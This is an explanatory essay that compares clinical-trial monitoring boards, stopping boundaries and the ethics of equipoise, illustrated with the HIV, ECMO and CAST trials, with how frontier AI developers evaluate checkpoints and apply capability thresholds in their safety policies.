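# Clinical trial stopping rules and data monitoring boards as models for AI development decisions

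## What a monitored clinical trial is, and what it is compared with in AI

A clinical trial is an experiment that tests a medical treatment on people. Large trials can take years, and the people in charge may learn something important from the accumulating results long before the planned end. Before a trial begins, its designers therefore schedule interim analyses, which are planned examinations of the results so far. They also set stopping boundaries, the values at which an interim result calls for stopping the trial, or at least deciding whether to stop. An independent monitoring board (also called a data monitoring committee, or a data and safety monitoring board) sees the interim results first and recommends whether to continue.

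Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, make similar decisions. They train a model over weeks or months, test it for dangerous abilities along the way, and choose whether to train it further, use it or release it while the evidence is still incomplete. Little published work examines in detail whether the procedures used in clinical trials would suit those choices.

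### The randomized trial

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign participants at random, for example by computer, to groups called arms. One arm receives the new treatment, and the control arm receives the standard treatment or a placebo, an inert substitute. Because assignment is random, the arms differ in age and health at the start only by luck. If they later fare differently, the cause is either the treatment or luck.

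Researchers usually also conceal which treatment each participant receives, which is called blinding or masking. A doctor who knows that a patient is on the new drug may examine that patient more hopefully, and a patient who knows may report feeling better. The endpoint is the outcome the trial measures, such as death within five years. A written plan called the protocol sets out who may enter, what each arm receives, the endpoint and the number of participants needed. The sponsor is the company, university or government agency that runs and pays for the trial.

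New drugs go through trials in phases. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1998), a typical phase I trial exposes a small number of people to relatively high risk, often in the first human use of the drug. Phase II trials involve more people and start with better information about the risks. Phase III trials often compare the new treatment with a standard one, in many people and over a longer time. Monitoring boards mostly oversee phase III trials.

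### Telling an effect from luck

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 participants in a trial have died, 5 of the 500 on the new drug and 15 of the 500 in the control arm. The drug looks good, but 20 deaths are not many. To judge the result, a statistician starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the drug makes no difference to the risk of death. If that were true, each death would be about equally likely to occur in either arm, like the toss of a coin. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

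That 4% is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the drug is useless. That probability also depends on how promising the drug was before the trial, which isn't part of the p-value calculation.

In many trials, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect. In the example, 15 to 5 would qualify, but 14 to 6, with a p-value of about 0.12, would not. The threshold sets the false-positive rate, or type I error rate. If sponsors tested many drugs that did nothing, about one trial in twenty would still meet this threshold. Missing a real effect is called type II error, and sponsors guard against it by making the trial large enough. Both error rates assume that the results are analyzed only once. Each additional analysis is another chance for an impressive split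 to arise by luck, so stopping boundaries at interim analyses are usually much stricter than 0.05.

### The conflict at an interim analysis

Suppose the 15-to-5 split appears halfway through the trial. The next patient has an even chance of being assigned to the arm that seems to be doing worse. *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees* (Ashby and Machin, 1993) describes this as a potential conflict between the interests of patients about to enter and the wider interest in a reasonably definitive answer. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* includes a related distinction, drawn by the French statisticians Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz, between individual and collective ethics. Individual ethics means doing the best possible for each patient at the time of treatment, and collective ethics means seeking the greatest total benefit across the group.

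DeMets, Furberg and Friedman point out in *Monitoring Committees* that if a trial ends before its results are persuasive, doctors may go on treating patients as before, and the participants will then have taken their risks for nothing. If the trial goes on too long, more participants are harmed. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of research ethics, places the well-being of participants above the interests of society. DeMets and his co-authors accept this priority but report that boards still struggle with cases where the right decision is unclear.

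Board members disagree about how serious the conflict is. In *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, an interview study of boards for trials in newborn intensive care, one member thought it might be justifiable to let more deaths accumulate if the firmer evidence would persuade doctors to treat later babies differently. Another thought the two ethics coincide, because present participants and future patients both need a correct result.

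An HIV trial from the early 1990s gives the second view some support. Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets (2002), in *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, recount how it compared two drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, in 467 patients whom the first-line drug had not helped. At the first interim analysis, in August 1991, the disease had progressed in 19 patients on didanosine against 39 on zalcitabine, and 6 had died against 12. The p-value for progression was 0.009. This fell well short of the boundary in the protocol for so early a look, and the board recommended carrying on. Over the next year the lead disappeared. By September 1992 the counts stood at 157 progressions on didanosine and 152 on zalcitabine, with 100 deaths against 88, and the final results slightly favored zalcitabine. Anyone who had stopped the trial at the first look, out of concern for the patients in it, would have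 steered later patients toward didanosine on the strength of an advantage that did not last. (One trial cannot show how often early leads vanish, of course, and some of them hold.)

At an interim analysis, the board can recommend stopping the trial, but it usually recommends continuing unchanged. It can also recommend changes, such as a lower dose, tighter entry criteria if harm falls mainly on one subgroup, a new warning in the consent form, or the removal of one arm from a multi-arm trial. It can also recommend a pause. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) suggests that a short trial with serious safety concerns could build in pauses so that the board reviews the data before the next group enrolls.

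Boards recommend an early end on three main grounds:

- harm, when participants on the new treatment are doing worse or suffering serious side effects that its benefits are unlikely to outweigh;
- benefit, when the evidence in favor of the treatment is already compelling;
- futility, when the trial is very unlikely to reach a useful positive result, because the treatment shows no sign of working or because too few people are enrolling.

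A trial can also end because a different trial has answered its question first. In all these cases the board advises the sponsor. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025) recommends that the sponsor make the final decision if the two cannot agree.

### How separate boards arose

In the 1960s, the people running a trial watched the results themselves. The Coronary Drug Project, which began enrolling in 1965, compared five drugs that alter blood fats with a placebo in 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack. Its funder, the National Heart Institute (part of NIH), was unsure how best to organize so large a study and asked a committee led by Bernard Greenberg of the University of North Carolina for advice. The committee delivered the Greenberg Report in 1967, but no journal published it until 1988.

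DeMets and colleagues report that Greenberg's committee judged it "almost essential" to have an advisory board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the trial. The committee also wanted a way to end a trial early if the data answered the question sooner than expected, the trial could not achieve its aims, or scientific advances had made it superfluous. FDA's reasoning for an outside board is that someone has to check interim data to keep participants safe, but the people who designed and run the trial may not be fully objective about what they find.

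Until 1968, the Coronary Drug Project's investigators received the trial's outcome data as it accumulated. In April of that year, its policy board recommended withholding the data from the investigators and having a new safety monitoring committee review it regularly. The committee had little independence at first, because most of its members were institute staff or people working on the trial. It also included one outside statistician, and more outside experts joined later.

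Other NIH institutes adopted the arrangement over the following decades, with many variations. *Issues in regulatory guidelines for data monitoring committees* (DeMets, Califf and colleagues, 2004) summarizes a 1995 survey that found boards in about three-quarters of 82 multi-center NIH trials and about a third of 42 single-center ones. In 1998 NIH began requiring boards for the multi-site trials it supports wherever the treatment carries potential risk. Companies adopted boards later, as they began to run more trials with death or serious illness as the endpoint.

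Monitoring boards are in general use, but they have never been universal. FDA's regulations require one only for certain emergency research that proceeds without the participants' consent, and its 2006 guidance recommends against the expense for most studies. The agency's thinking has since moved toward wider use. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in* (2024), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that boards now oversee a broader range of trials than those with a risk of death or serious illness. The draft it summarizes, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), had not taken effect by July 2026.

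### How developers train, test and release a model

The AI counterpart of a trial begins with a training run. A large AI model is a program whose behavior depends on billions or more numbers called weights. During the run, software on thousands of specialized chips repeatedly feeds the model text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly. Further training follows, much of it by trial and error on tasks that software can score. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so they can test the model partway through, go back to an earlier state after a fault, or stop and resume later.

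A model can affect the world well before its public release. Employees may use it to write code or run experiments, even while it is still being trained. The developer can later release it through an online service that the developer controls and can withdraw, or by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do. The ones that matter most here test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or automating AI research. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Developers try to elicit the model's full capability before they rely on a low score.

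A frontier safety policy is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm in place before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have them in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

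Nine policies also state how often evaluations take place, typically during training and before and after deployment. Eight include conditions for halting development, which are the closest thing in current AI practice to a stopping rule. The resemblance is loose, because a stopping boundary in a trial is a number, whereas most developers describe their thresholds in words. METR identifies xAI and Magic as the two that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The policies began as voluntary commitments, and all twelve include provisions for revising them. Some outside rules now exist alongside them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk.

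Neither FDA nor METR sets the two practices side by side, so the pairings below are interpretive.

| Part of a trial | Nearest counterpart in AI development | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, who consents to the treatment and bears its risks | Users and members of the public whom the model may affect | **No good counterpart** |
| Treatment | The model, or the further training that changes it | Partial |
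| Dose | The amount of training, or the breadth of access that people have to the model and that the model has to other systems | Partial |
| Control arm | None for a training run as a whole; some evaluations compare people working with and without the model | **No good counterpart** |
| Endpoint | The result of a capability evaluation | Partial |
| Interim analysis | Evaluation of a checkpoint during training | Close |
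| Stopping boundary | A capability threshold in a frontier safety policy | Partial |
| Sponsor | The developer | Close |
| Monitoring board | The developer's internal safety committee, or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor working inside the developer with access to unreleased models) | Partial |
| Regulator | Public authorities that enforce laws such as Senate Bill 53; neither that law nor the European code licenses a training run in advance | Partial |

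## When it is acceptable to start or continue a risky experiment

In a randomized trial, chance decides which treatment a patient gets. Doctors don't ordinarily choose treatments this way, so randomization needs a justification. The usual one is equipoise, a state of uncertainty about which of the compared treatments is better. While the uncertainty lasts, nobody who enrolls is knowingly given the worse treatment. Once it ends, this justification no longer holds. Writers on research ethics disagree about whose uncertainty matters, and some would drop the requirement altogether.

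### Whose uncertainty counts

Charles Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, introduced the term "equipoise" in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*, which is mainly about randomized trials (Dove 2017, reviewing a 2016 reissue). Fried started from the loyalty a doctor owes each patient, which he described as "unqualified fidelity to that patient's health" (quoted in London, *Equipoise*, 2020). On this view, the doctor weighs the possible benefits and harms of each treatment by how likely they are. If drug A comes out ahead of drug B for this patient, the doctor has to prescribe A, and may randomize only if the two are tied.

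The evidence for two treatments is rarely exactly balanced, and the balance doesn't last. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called this balance "theoretical equipoise" and complained that the slightest evidence upsets it. Even a hunch can upset it, or a graph whose scale makes two survival curves look further apart. The findings that make a new treatment worth testing will usually sway the investigator a little before the first patient enrolls. Once the trial is running, the first pair of patients contributes as much to the statistical comparison as the last pair, so a doctor who worries about equipoise near the end should have worried at the beginning too. Freedman thought the problem was already harming trials in practice, and he cites a breast cancer trial that failed for lack of patients, largely because the investigators favored one of the treatments.

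London adds that Fried's rule picks out the wrong trials. If doctors have good evidence that two drugs work equally well, they are in perfect equipoise, so the rule allows a trial comparing the drugs even though doctors could learn almost nothing from it.

Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, concerns uncertainty in the profession rather than in the individual doctor. It exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about the preferred treatment, or soon will because a promising new one has appeared. Individual doctors may hold strong preferences, as long as they recognize that colleagues they consider responsible and competent prefer the other treatment. Freedman considers a trial ethical only if clinical equipoise exists at the start and the design makes it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will end the disagreement. The second condition rules out, for example, trials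 run in circumstances so artificial that practicing doctors would ignore the results.

London gives an example in which some experts on a disease are convinced that treatment A is better and others are convinced that B is. None of them is uncertain in Fried's sense, so Fried's rule forbids a trial. Patients still receive A or B, depending on which doctor is on call or lives nearby, and the profession learns nothing from it. London calls Fried's position self-defeating because it denies patients the evidence without giving them better treatment in the meantime.

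Freedman concedes that investigators who prefer treatment B would want it for their own families. He still thinks they may randomize other people, because society licenses doctors for knowledge that their profession has validated, not for their skill at guessing. If the preference is strong, he thinks they should tell patients about it and explain that equally competent colleagues don't share it.

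### How equipoise ends during a trial

According to Freedman, clinical equipoise ends when the evidence for B is so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favor A. This can happen well before the trial's scheduled end, for example if the treatment works much better than anyone expected or has worse side effects. Results that merely lean toward B don't end it. Didanosine's early lead in the 1991 HIV trial was probably a result of this kind, since 6 deaths against 12 would hardly have convinced every open-minded specialist.

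Only people who have seen the interim results can make this judgment, and in most large trials that means the monitoring board. Freedman was less persuaded by another argument for boards, that they preserve doctors' uncertainty by keeping the results from them. He compared doctors who agree to this with one who never calls the laboratory for a patient's test results. He accepted that boards help keep a trial free of bias, but he argued that a trial is acceptable because informed experts disagree, and that the investigators' ignorance of the results doesn't make it more acceptable.

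None of this yields a fixed threshold for stopping, because the evidence needed to convince doubters depends on what they believed beforehand, how much they worry about side effects that have not had time to appear, and how they weigh survival against quality of life. A p-value of 0.01 might convince nearly everyone about a cheap drug with a familiar mechanism and hardly anyone about a dangerous operation. Freedman admits that human judgment is somewhat arbitrary here, but he asks whether a board facing a strong trend must continue merely because other people insist on an arbitrary statistical benchmark. A stopping boundary limits how often chance will mislead the board. It does not measure whether informed people still disagree, so crossing it is neither necessary nor sufficient to convince the doubters.

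Equipoise can also end without anyone acting on it. Arguing one side of the debate *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, Hey, London and Weijer (2017) cite a review of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery. The estimate of its effect had stabilized after 12 trials. The remaining 52 exposed thousands of patients to inferior care for little scientific gain, and each presumably had its own ethics approval.

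### Whether a doctor's duty is the right foundation

Freedman changed whose uncertainty counts, but he kept Fried's assumption that a doctor running a trial owes participants what any doctor owes a patient. Brody (2003) calls this assumption the similarity position in *Clinical Care vs. Clinical Research*. The opposing view, the difference position, is that care and research are fundamentally different activities and need different ethics. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody (2003) defend the difference position in *A critique of clinical equipoise* and conclude that clinical equipoise should be abandoned.

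Miller and Brody expanded their argument in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), which separates two principles that equipoise treats as one. The first is that a trial should start with an honest null hypothesis, meaning that nobody yet knows the answer. The second is that no participant should receive a treatment known to be inferior. A trial of a new antidepressant against a placebo can satisfy the first principle, because nobody knows whether the new drug works better than a placebo, and still violate the second, because established antidepressants are known to. Miller and Brody think such a trial can be acceptable if the risks to participants are modest and the knowledge is worth having.

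They also doubt that equipoise honors the doctor's duty. A doctor's job is to judge what suits the individual patient. A doctor who assigns pills by coin toss and doesn't know which one the patient is taking is not doing that, even if both are reasonable treatments. Trials also include biopsies, scans and spinal taps that only serve to measure results. No doctor could justify these as treatment, yet defenders of equipoise allow them. Annette Rid and Franklin Miller extend this argument in their half of the 2017 debate. A trial of stents (small tubes that hold an artery open) may put patients through an extra heart catheterization purely for research, so they find it hard to see why a trial of an angina drug may not use a placebo of similar risk.

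In *Equipoise and the Duty of Care in Clinical Research*, Paul Miller and Charles Weijer (2007) reply that critics of clinical equipoise offer no definite alternative. Franklin Miller had written that no formula exists for deciding when knowledge justifies a risk to participants, and that the decision takes careful judgment. Paul Miller and Weijer agree that no formula is needed, but argue that an ethics committee needs a standard whose reasons the public can examine. Without one, participants' safety depends on the committee's unchecked discretion. Their own method, component analysis, splits a trial into parts. Treatments must satisfy clinical equipoise, while purely scientific procedures must carry the least possible risk and be reasonable in view of the knowledge they produce. They also note that the critics say investigators should provide appropriate care to severely ill participants,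 which resembles the duty the critics reject.

London defends equipoise without relying on the doctor's duty. He points out that economists and psychologists also run randomized trials, and that whether a risk is acceptable can't depend on whether the investigator is a doctor. He starts from the principle that research must not undermine any participant's standing as the moral equal of the other participants and of the people the research will benefit. For threats to a person's basic interests, such as serious illness, each treatment in the trial must be one that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for that person. The rule is looser for minor complaints, so a placebo is acceptable in a trial of a baldness remedy. Risks imposed purely for scientific purposes must stay within what society accepts in comparable public service, and he suggests paramedics and volunteer firefighters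 as benchmarks.

Rid and Miller answer that this doesn't remove the inconsistency between the catheter and the placebo, and they may be right. But London's version explains why equipoise should matter when no doctor is involved, and any use of equipoise outside medicine needs such an explanation.

### The ECMO trials

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) supports the heart and lungs of patients whose lungs are failing. Surgeons place tubes in a large vein and an artery in the neck, and a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body while the lungs rest. The patient needs a continuous blood thinner, which can cause bleeding, including in the brain. Researchers have tested ECMO in newborns in several randomized trials. Before three of these trials, in Michigan, Boston and the UK, some doctors thought it was already known whether ECMO worked.

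*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for newborn respiratory failure*, by the Michigan team that ran the earliest trial in newborns, reports that 25 of 45 babies survived after being referred for ECMO when maximal conventional therapy failed. It concludes that ECMO reduced deaths and notes that a randomized study was under way. If the team believed this conclusion, Fried's rule would have barred it from randomizing anybody.

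In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) tried to limit the problem with a design called randomized play-the-winner. It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. A survival on ECMO or a death on conventional care adds an ECMO ball, while a death on ECMO or a survival on conventional care adds a conventional-care ball, so later babies are more likely to get whichever treatment is doing better. Of the 12 babies, 11 received ECMO and survived, and the one on conventional care died.

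The trial did not settle the argument, because its result could have arisen by chance. If exactly one of the 12 babies had been bound to die whatever the treatment, and each was equally likely to be the one on conventional care, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 12. The shifting odds complicate the calculation, but a comparison with only one baby in an arm would still be weak. Much of the case for ECMO therefore rested on older records, which suggested that 80% to 90% of babies this sick would die without it. Dworetz, Moya and colleagues (1989), in *Survival of Infants With Persistent Pulmonary Hypertension Without Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, used hospital records to check that figure, since conventional care might have improved. Meanwhile, Bartlett reported in a later case series that several centers had already made ECMO their treatment of choice for full-term babies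 who did not respond to conventional care.

A team in Boston then ran a second trial. Its rule was to stop randomizing at the fourth death in either arm and give all later babies whichever treatment had done better. O'Rourke and colleagues (1989), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates*, report 4 deaths among 10 babies on conventional care and none among 9 on ECMO. The next 20 babies received ECMO, and 19 survived. All the babies had met criteria that predicted an 85% chance of dying. At that rate, the fourth death on conventional care should have come after about five babies, but that arm had enrolled ten. The older records had evidently made conventional care look worse than it was in Boston, which gave doubters some support although the trial favored ECMO. The randomized evidence was also still weak, with a p-value of about 0.09 by a standard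 test that ignores the stopping rule.

*Pediatric ECMO Research*, a review of the field, notes disputes over how both early trials assigned babies and obtained consent. In Boston, the doctors asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. The other parents did not learn that their babies were in a trial, because the doctors reasoned that these babies were getting the usual care.

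British doctors still disagreed about ECMO. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) describes the treatment as controversial because people interpreted the existing evidence differently. The trial compared referral to one of five ECMO centers with continued conventional care, and its endpoint was survival to one year without severe disability. It ended early on the advice of its monitoring board. Of the 93 babies referred for ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 on conventional care.

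| Trial | How babies got their treatment | Deaths, ECMO arm | Deaths, conventional arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, 1985 | Odds shifted toward the treatment doing better | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| O'Rourke and colleagues, 1989, randomized phase | Even odds until the fourth death in either arm | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996 | Even odds of referral to an ECMO center | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

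This ended most of the disagreement. Perreault (2002), in *ECMO or no ECMO*, treats the UK trial as definitive proof that ECMO works in newborns. If the babies assigned to conventional care had died at the same rate as those in the ECMO arm, about 24 fewer of them would have died. It is less clear whether the trial caused those extra deaths, because without it many of the babies in both arms might have received conventional care.

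The UK trial was acceptable by Freedman's standard because competent specialists disagreed and the trial was large enough to settle the question. The Boston trial is harder to judge. Doctors at the centers that had adopted ECMO could say that equipoise had already ended, while doctors elsewhere could say that one death in a control arm had not ended it. Clinical equipoise includes no rule for choosing which of these communities to consult. An answer for one group of patients also does not carry over to another. The protocol of *CESAR*, a later British trial of ECMO in adults, makes a new claim of equipoise and models its design on the UK newborn trial.

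### Applying the test to AI development

None of these writers applies equipoise to AI development. The version based on a doctor's duty can't apply, because a developer has no patients. London's version might, since it is based on what people owe one another as equals. The choice would be between training a model further now and waiting, perhaps until better evaluations or safeguards exist. Well-informed people disagree about this choice and can see that the other side has arguments, so a kind of equipoise exists.

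Freedman's first condition, disagreement among experts, is too easily met in AI. In medicine, such disagreement makes either treatment acceptable. Applied to AI, the same rule would let a developer either continue or wait whenever a reasonable minority of experts favored continuing, however many others thought it reckless. Freedman's second condition is harder to satisfy. He requires an experiment whose design could end the disagreement, and developers mostly train models to get better models. Evaluating a new model may establish whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, but the evaluation can't compare a world in which the developer continued with one in which it waited, because there is no control arm.

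Equipoise also compares two options for the same patient, who gets both the benefits and the side effects of a treatment. London's test depends on this, because the experts have to recommend the treatment *for that person*. An expert could recommend further AI training in good faith for the public's sake, expecting new medicines or cheaper services. But the developer and its investors would collect a large share of the gains, while people who never use the model could bear some of the worst harms. Those people cannot decline to take part, whereas a patient who distrusts both treatments in a trial can stay out. Freedman treats that as the patient's right even when the profession is evenly split.

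Clinical equipoise also depends on who the experts are. Medical investigators have stakes of their own, as the ECMO pioneers did, but equipoise was credible because many other doctors treated the same babies and gained little from either answer. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. Outsiders may be more disinterested, but they often haven't seen the unreleased model, and some have built reputations on warning about such models. A count of these experts' opinions could reflect where they work as much as it reflects the evidence.

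Perhaps the largest difference is that AI experts disagree about the chance of a rare event. With ECMO and conventional care, the outcomes were common, so a few dozen babies could move opinion and 185 could nearly settle the question. Suppose instead that one group of experts puts the chance of catastrophe from each training run at 2%, another puts it at 0.01%, and an observer initially considers the two views equally likely. After one uneventful run, the observer should still give the first view a 49.5% chance of being right. If uneventful runs are the only evidence, it would take about 150 of them to bring that below 5%. If the first group is right, a catastrophe during those 150 runs would be about 95% likely. The experts could therefore go on disagreeing in good faith until a catastrophe proved the first group right.

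Real developers have other evidence, such as evaluations and near misses, so actual disagreement might shrink faster than this. Even so, someone who thinks continuing is probably fine and someone who thinks it carries a 2% chance of disaster may agree on the most likely outcome. Calling this a balance between two options hides the question of how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss, which is part of setting boundaries for harm.

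### People who never enrolled

Medical research can also endanger outsiders. For example, a volunteer in a vaccine study may infect a partner. The rules contain little about such bystanders. US federal regulations require ethics boards to weigh the risks to *subjects* against the expected benefits and knowledge, and say the boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the research discovers. A similar rule for AI would exclude most of what people worry about.

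Miller and Brody defend studies that deliberately infect volunteers, provided that the infection clears up by itself or is fully curable, an ethics board approves, doctors monitor the volunteers closely, and the volunteers give informed consent. These conditions protect the volunteers much more than anyone they might infect. In 2017 an ethics panel convened by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research considered a proposal to infect volunteers with Zika virus. It judged the study premature, partly because volunteers could pass the virus to sexual partners and so endanger a fetus. The volunteers' consent did not settle whether that risk was acceptable. In a 2019 review, Nir Eyal, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues still called the regulation of risk to bystanders "an unsettled frontier".

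London's benchmarks don't quite fill the gap either. Firefighters and paramedics choose their jobs, so the risks they accept are a poor guide to the risks that others may impose on people without their consent. Government limits on involuntary risks, such as those to people living near a chemical plant, would be a closer benchmark. In the Zika case, the panel could also identify who was at risk and how the virus would reach them, so investigators could in principle reduce the danger by isolating volunteers or testing them for longer. An AI developer can similarly restrict access to a model, but it has no comparable list of the people a failure would affect.

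### What a modified condition could do

There is still a reasonable case for keeping some form of equipoise as a minimum requirement for development, though meeting it would not be enough to justify proceeding. Freedman's second condition is the most useful part. Before a training run, a developer could write down what informed critics and supporters disagree about and which results would change minds on each side. If no result could change minds, the run may still be worth doing for commercial reasons, but the developer shouldn't defend its risks as necessary for settling the disagreement.

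The first condition needs more revision. Support for continuing would have to come from experts who have seen the relevant evidence, have no financial interest in the developer, and judge continuing to be good for the people exposed to the risk. A developer might object that waiting would let a less careful competitor take the lead, and the experts could consider that too. Disagreement among the experts should permit an experiment only if the risk to bystanders is below a set limit, because it can't replace the public's consent. Rid and Miller already want absolute upper limits on the risk to participants who consent, so adding a limit for people who haven't consented would not be a radical change.

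With those repairs, Freedman's account of how equipoise ends is useful because no list of capability thresholds will anticipate every bad result. If a model did something alarming that no threshold covered, the developer would still have to stop once no open-minded, informed expert favored continuing. Paul Miller and Weijer's reply to their critics also applies here. Outsiders can't check a developer's promise to use its judgment, but they can test a claim that independent experts still support continuing by asking those experts.

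The obvious weakness is the word "open-minded". A company with billions of dollars at stake can usually find a qualified person who favors continuing and describe that person as the reasonable minority. The aprotinin trials suggest that medicine has the same problem on a smaller scale. A modified condition would therefore provide little protection if the developer chose which experts' disagreement counted.

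## Choosing what to measure before the results arrive

An experiment can settle a disagreement only if both sides know beforehand what would count as an answer. In a clinical trial, the protocol names one primary endpoint, the outcome by which everyone will judge the treatment, and treats the other measurements as secondary. It also describes how and when statisticians will analyze the endpoint.

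Trials name one endpoint in advance because measuring many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a sponsor tests a useless drug, measures 20 unrelated outcomes, and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a success. The chance that at least one outcome qualifies by luck is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A sponsor who could choose the endpoint after seeing the results could report that outcome alone, and readers would think the false-positive rate was 5%.

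### What a protocol fixes

Researchers also have to decide who judges the endpoint. A death needs no interpretation, but two cardiologists may read the same heart tracing differently, so blinding matters here as well. *Convergent Hybrid Ablation Versus Catheter Ablation in Patients With Persistent Atrial Fibrillation* is a protocol for comparing two procedures for an irregular heartbeat. It calls for the recordings to be read by specialists who took no part in the procedure and don't know which one the patient had.

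Trials also need rules for participants who stop taking the drug or switch to the rival treatment. Most large trials count everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they went on to take, a rule known as intention to treat. Without it, someone who had seen the results could find plausible reasons to leave out patients whose outcomes they didn't like.

*Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol for a trial of emergency treatments for sepsis, allows only one interim analysis, after the first 500 participants (half the target) have completed 90 days of follow-up. The threshold for benefit is a p-value of 0.005 at that analysis and 0.05 at the end of the trial. The protocol has no fixed rule for stopping on safety grounds and leaves the monitoring board to judge harm.

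Sponsors register trials in public databases such as ClinicalTrials.gov so that outsiders can see what was planned. These databases record the primary endpoint and the planned size, and they keep dated copies of earlier entries. Since 2005, the editors of leading medical journals have required registration before the first patient enrolls as a condition of publication. A sponsor can still switch endpoints, but anyone who compares the published paper with the registry can see the change. The registry also shows trials that were never published.

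Investigators can legitimately change a protocol after the trial begins, as long as the people making the change haven't seen the results by arm. For example, if fewer participants are dying than expected, the sponsor may enroll more people, because the total number of deaths doesn't reveal which treatment is ahead. The same change is suspect if it comes from someone who has seen the results by arm, even if they act in good faith, because they can tell which changes would help the favored treatment.

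### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Deaths take a long time to accumulate, so researchers are often tempted to use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker or easier measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. In the 1980s, suppression of extra heartbeats looked to cardiologists like a good surrogate for survival after a heart attack. Many survivors have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with more of these beats die at about four times the rate of the others. Two approved drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively. As DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors widely believed that the drugs must therefore save lives, although no trial had found that they did.

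The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and the newer moricizine. The investigators then randomly assigned only those patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 80% to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. So the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate in everyone who entered the main trial. The investigators planned to randomize 4,400 patients, with death from arrhythmia as the primary endpoint, and hoped to detect a 30% reduction in sudden death.

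The trial's planners also chose a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit and assigns the whole 5% false-positive rate to that side. They reasoned that the trial's purpose was not to prove harm, and that a board would stop a harmful trial well before anyone had proof. The monitoring board met in March 1987, three months before enrollment began, and asked for stronger evidence of benefit, with a one-sided rate of 2.5%. That rate requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, the same as an ordinary two-sided test at 5%. The board also added a matching boundary for harm, which it did not expect to need and called advisory because it didn't want to be bound by it.

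The trial's planners had expected 425 sudden deaths, but this figure was later lowered to 300 because fewer patients on placebo were dying than predicted. Basing such a revision on the combined total for both arms is safer, because anyone who knows both that total and the placebo figure can work out how many patients on the drugs have died.

The board first saw outcomes in September 1988, with the arms labeled only as Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y. These 22 deaths were about 5% of the expected number, and the board chose not to find out which label was the placebo. Y was the active treatment. DeMets and Friedman note that 3 against 19 would have crossed the advisory boundary for harm if the board had calculated the test statistic. But several deaths had not yet reached the database, and including them would have made the count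 10 against 22, which was still worrying but inside the boundary.

By late January 1989 the staff compiling the data saw that the gap had grown and alerted the sponsor. On March 2 the board learned which treatment each arm was receiving. It asked the staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths, and in April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the number of deaths after an average of ten months.

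| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths or cardiac arrests due to arrhythmia | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Two years later the investigators still could not explain how the drugs killed people. The extra heartbeats may have been more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would leave the damage in place. That would explain a lack of benefit, but the drugs more than doubled the death rate, so they must also have done harm that the surrogate didn't capture.

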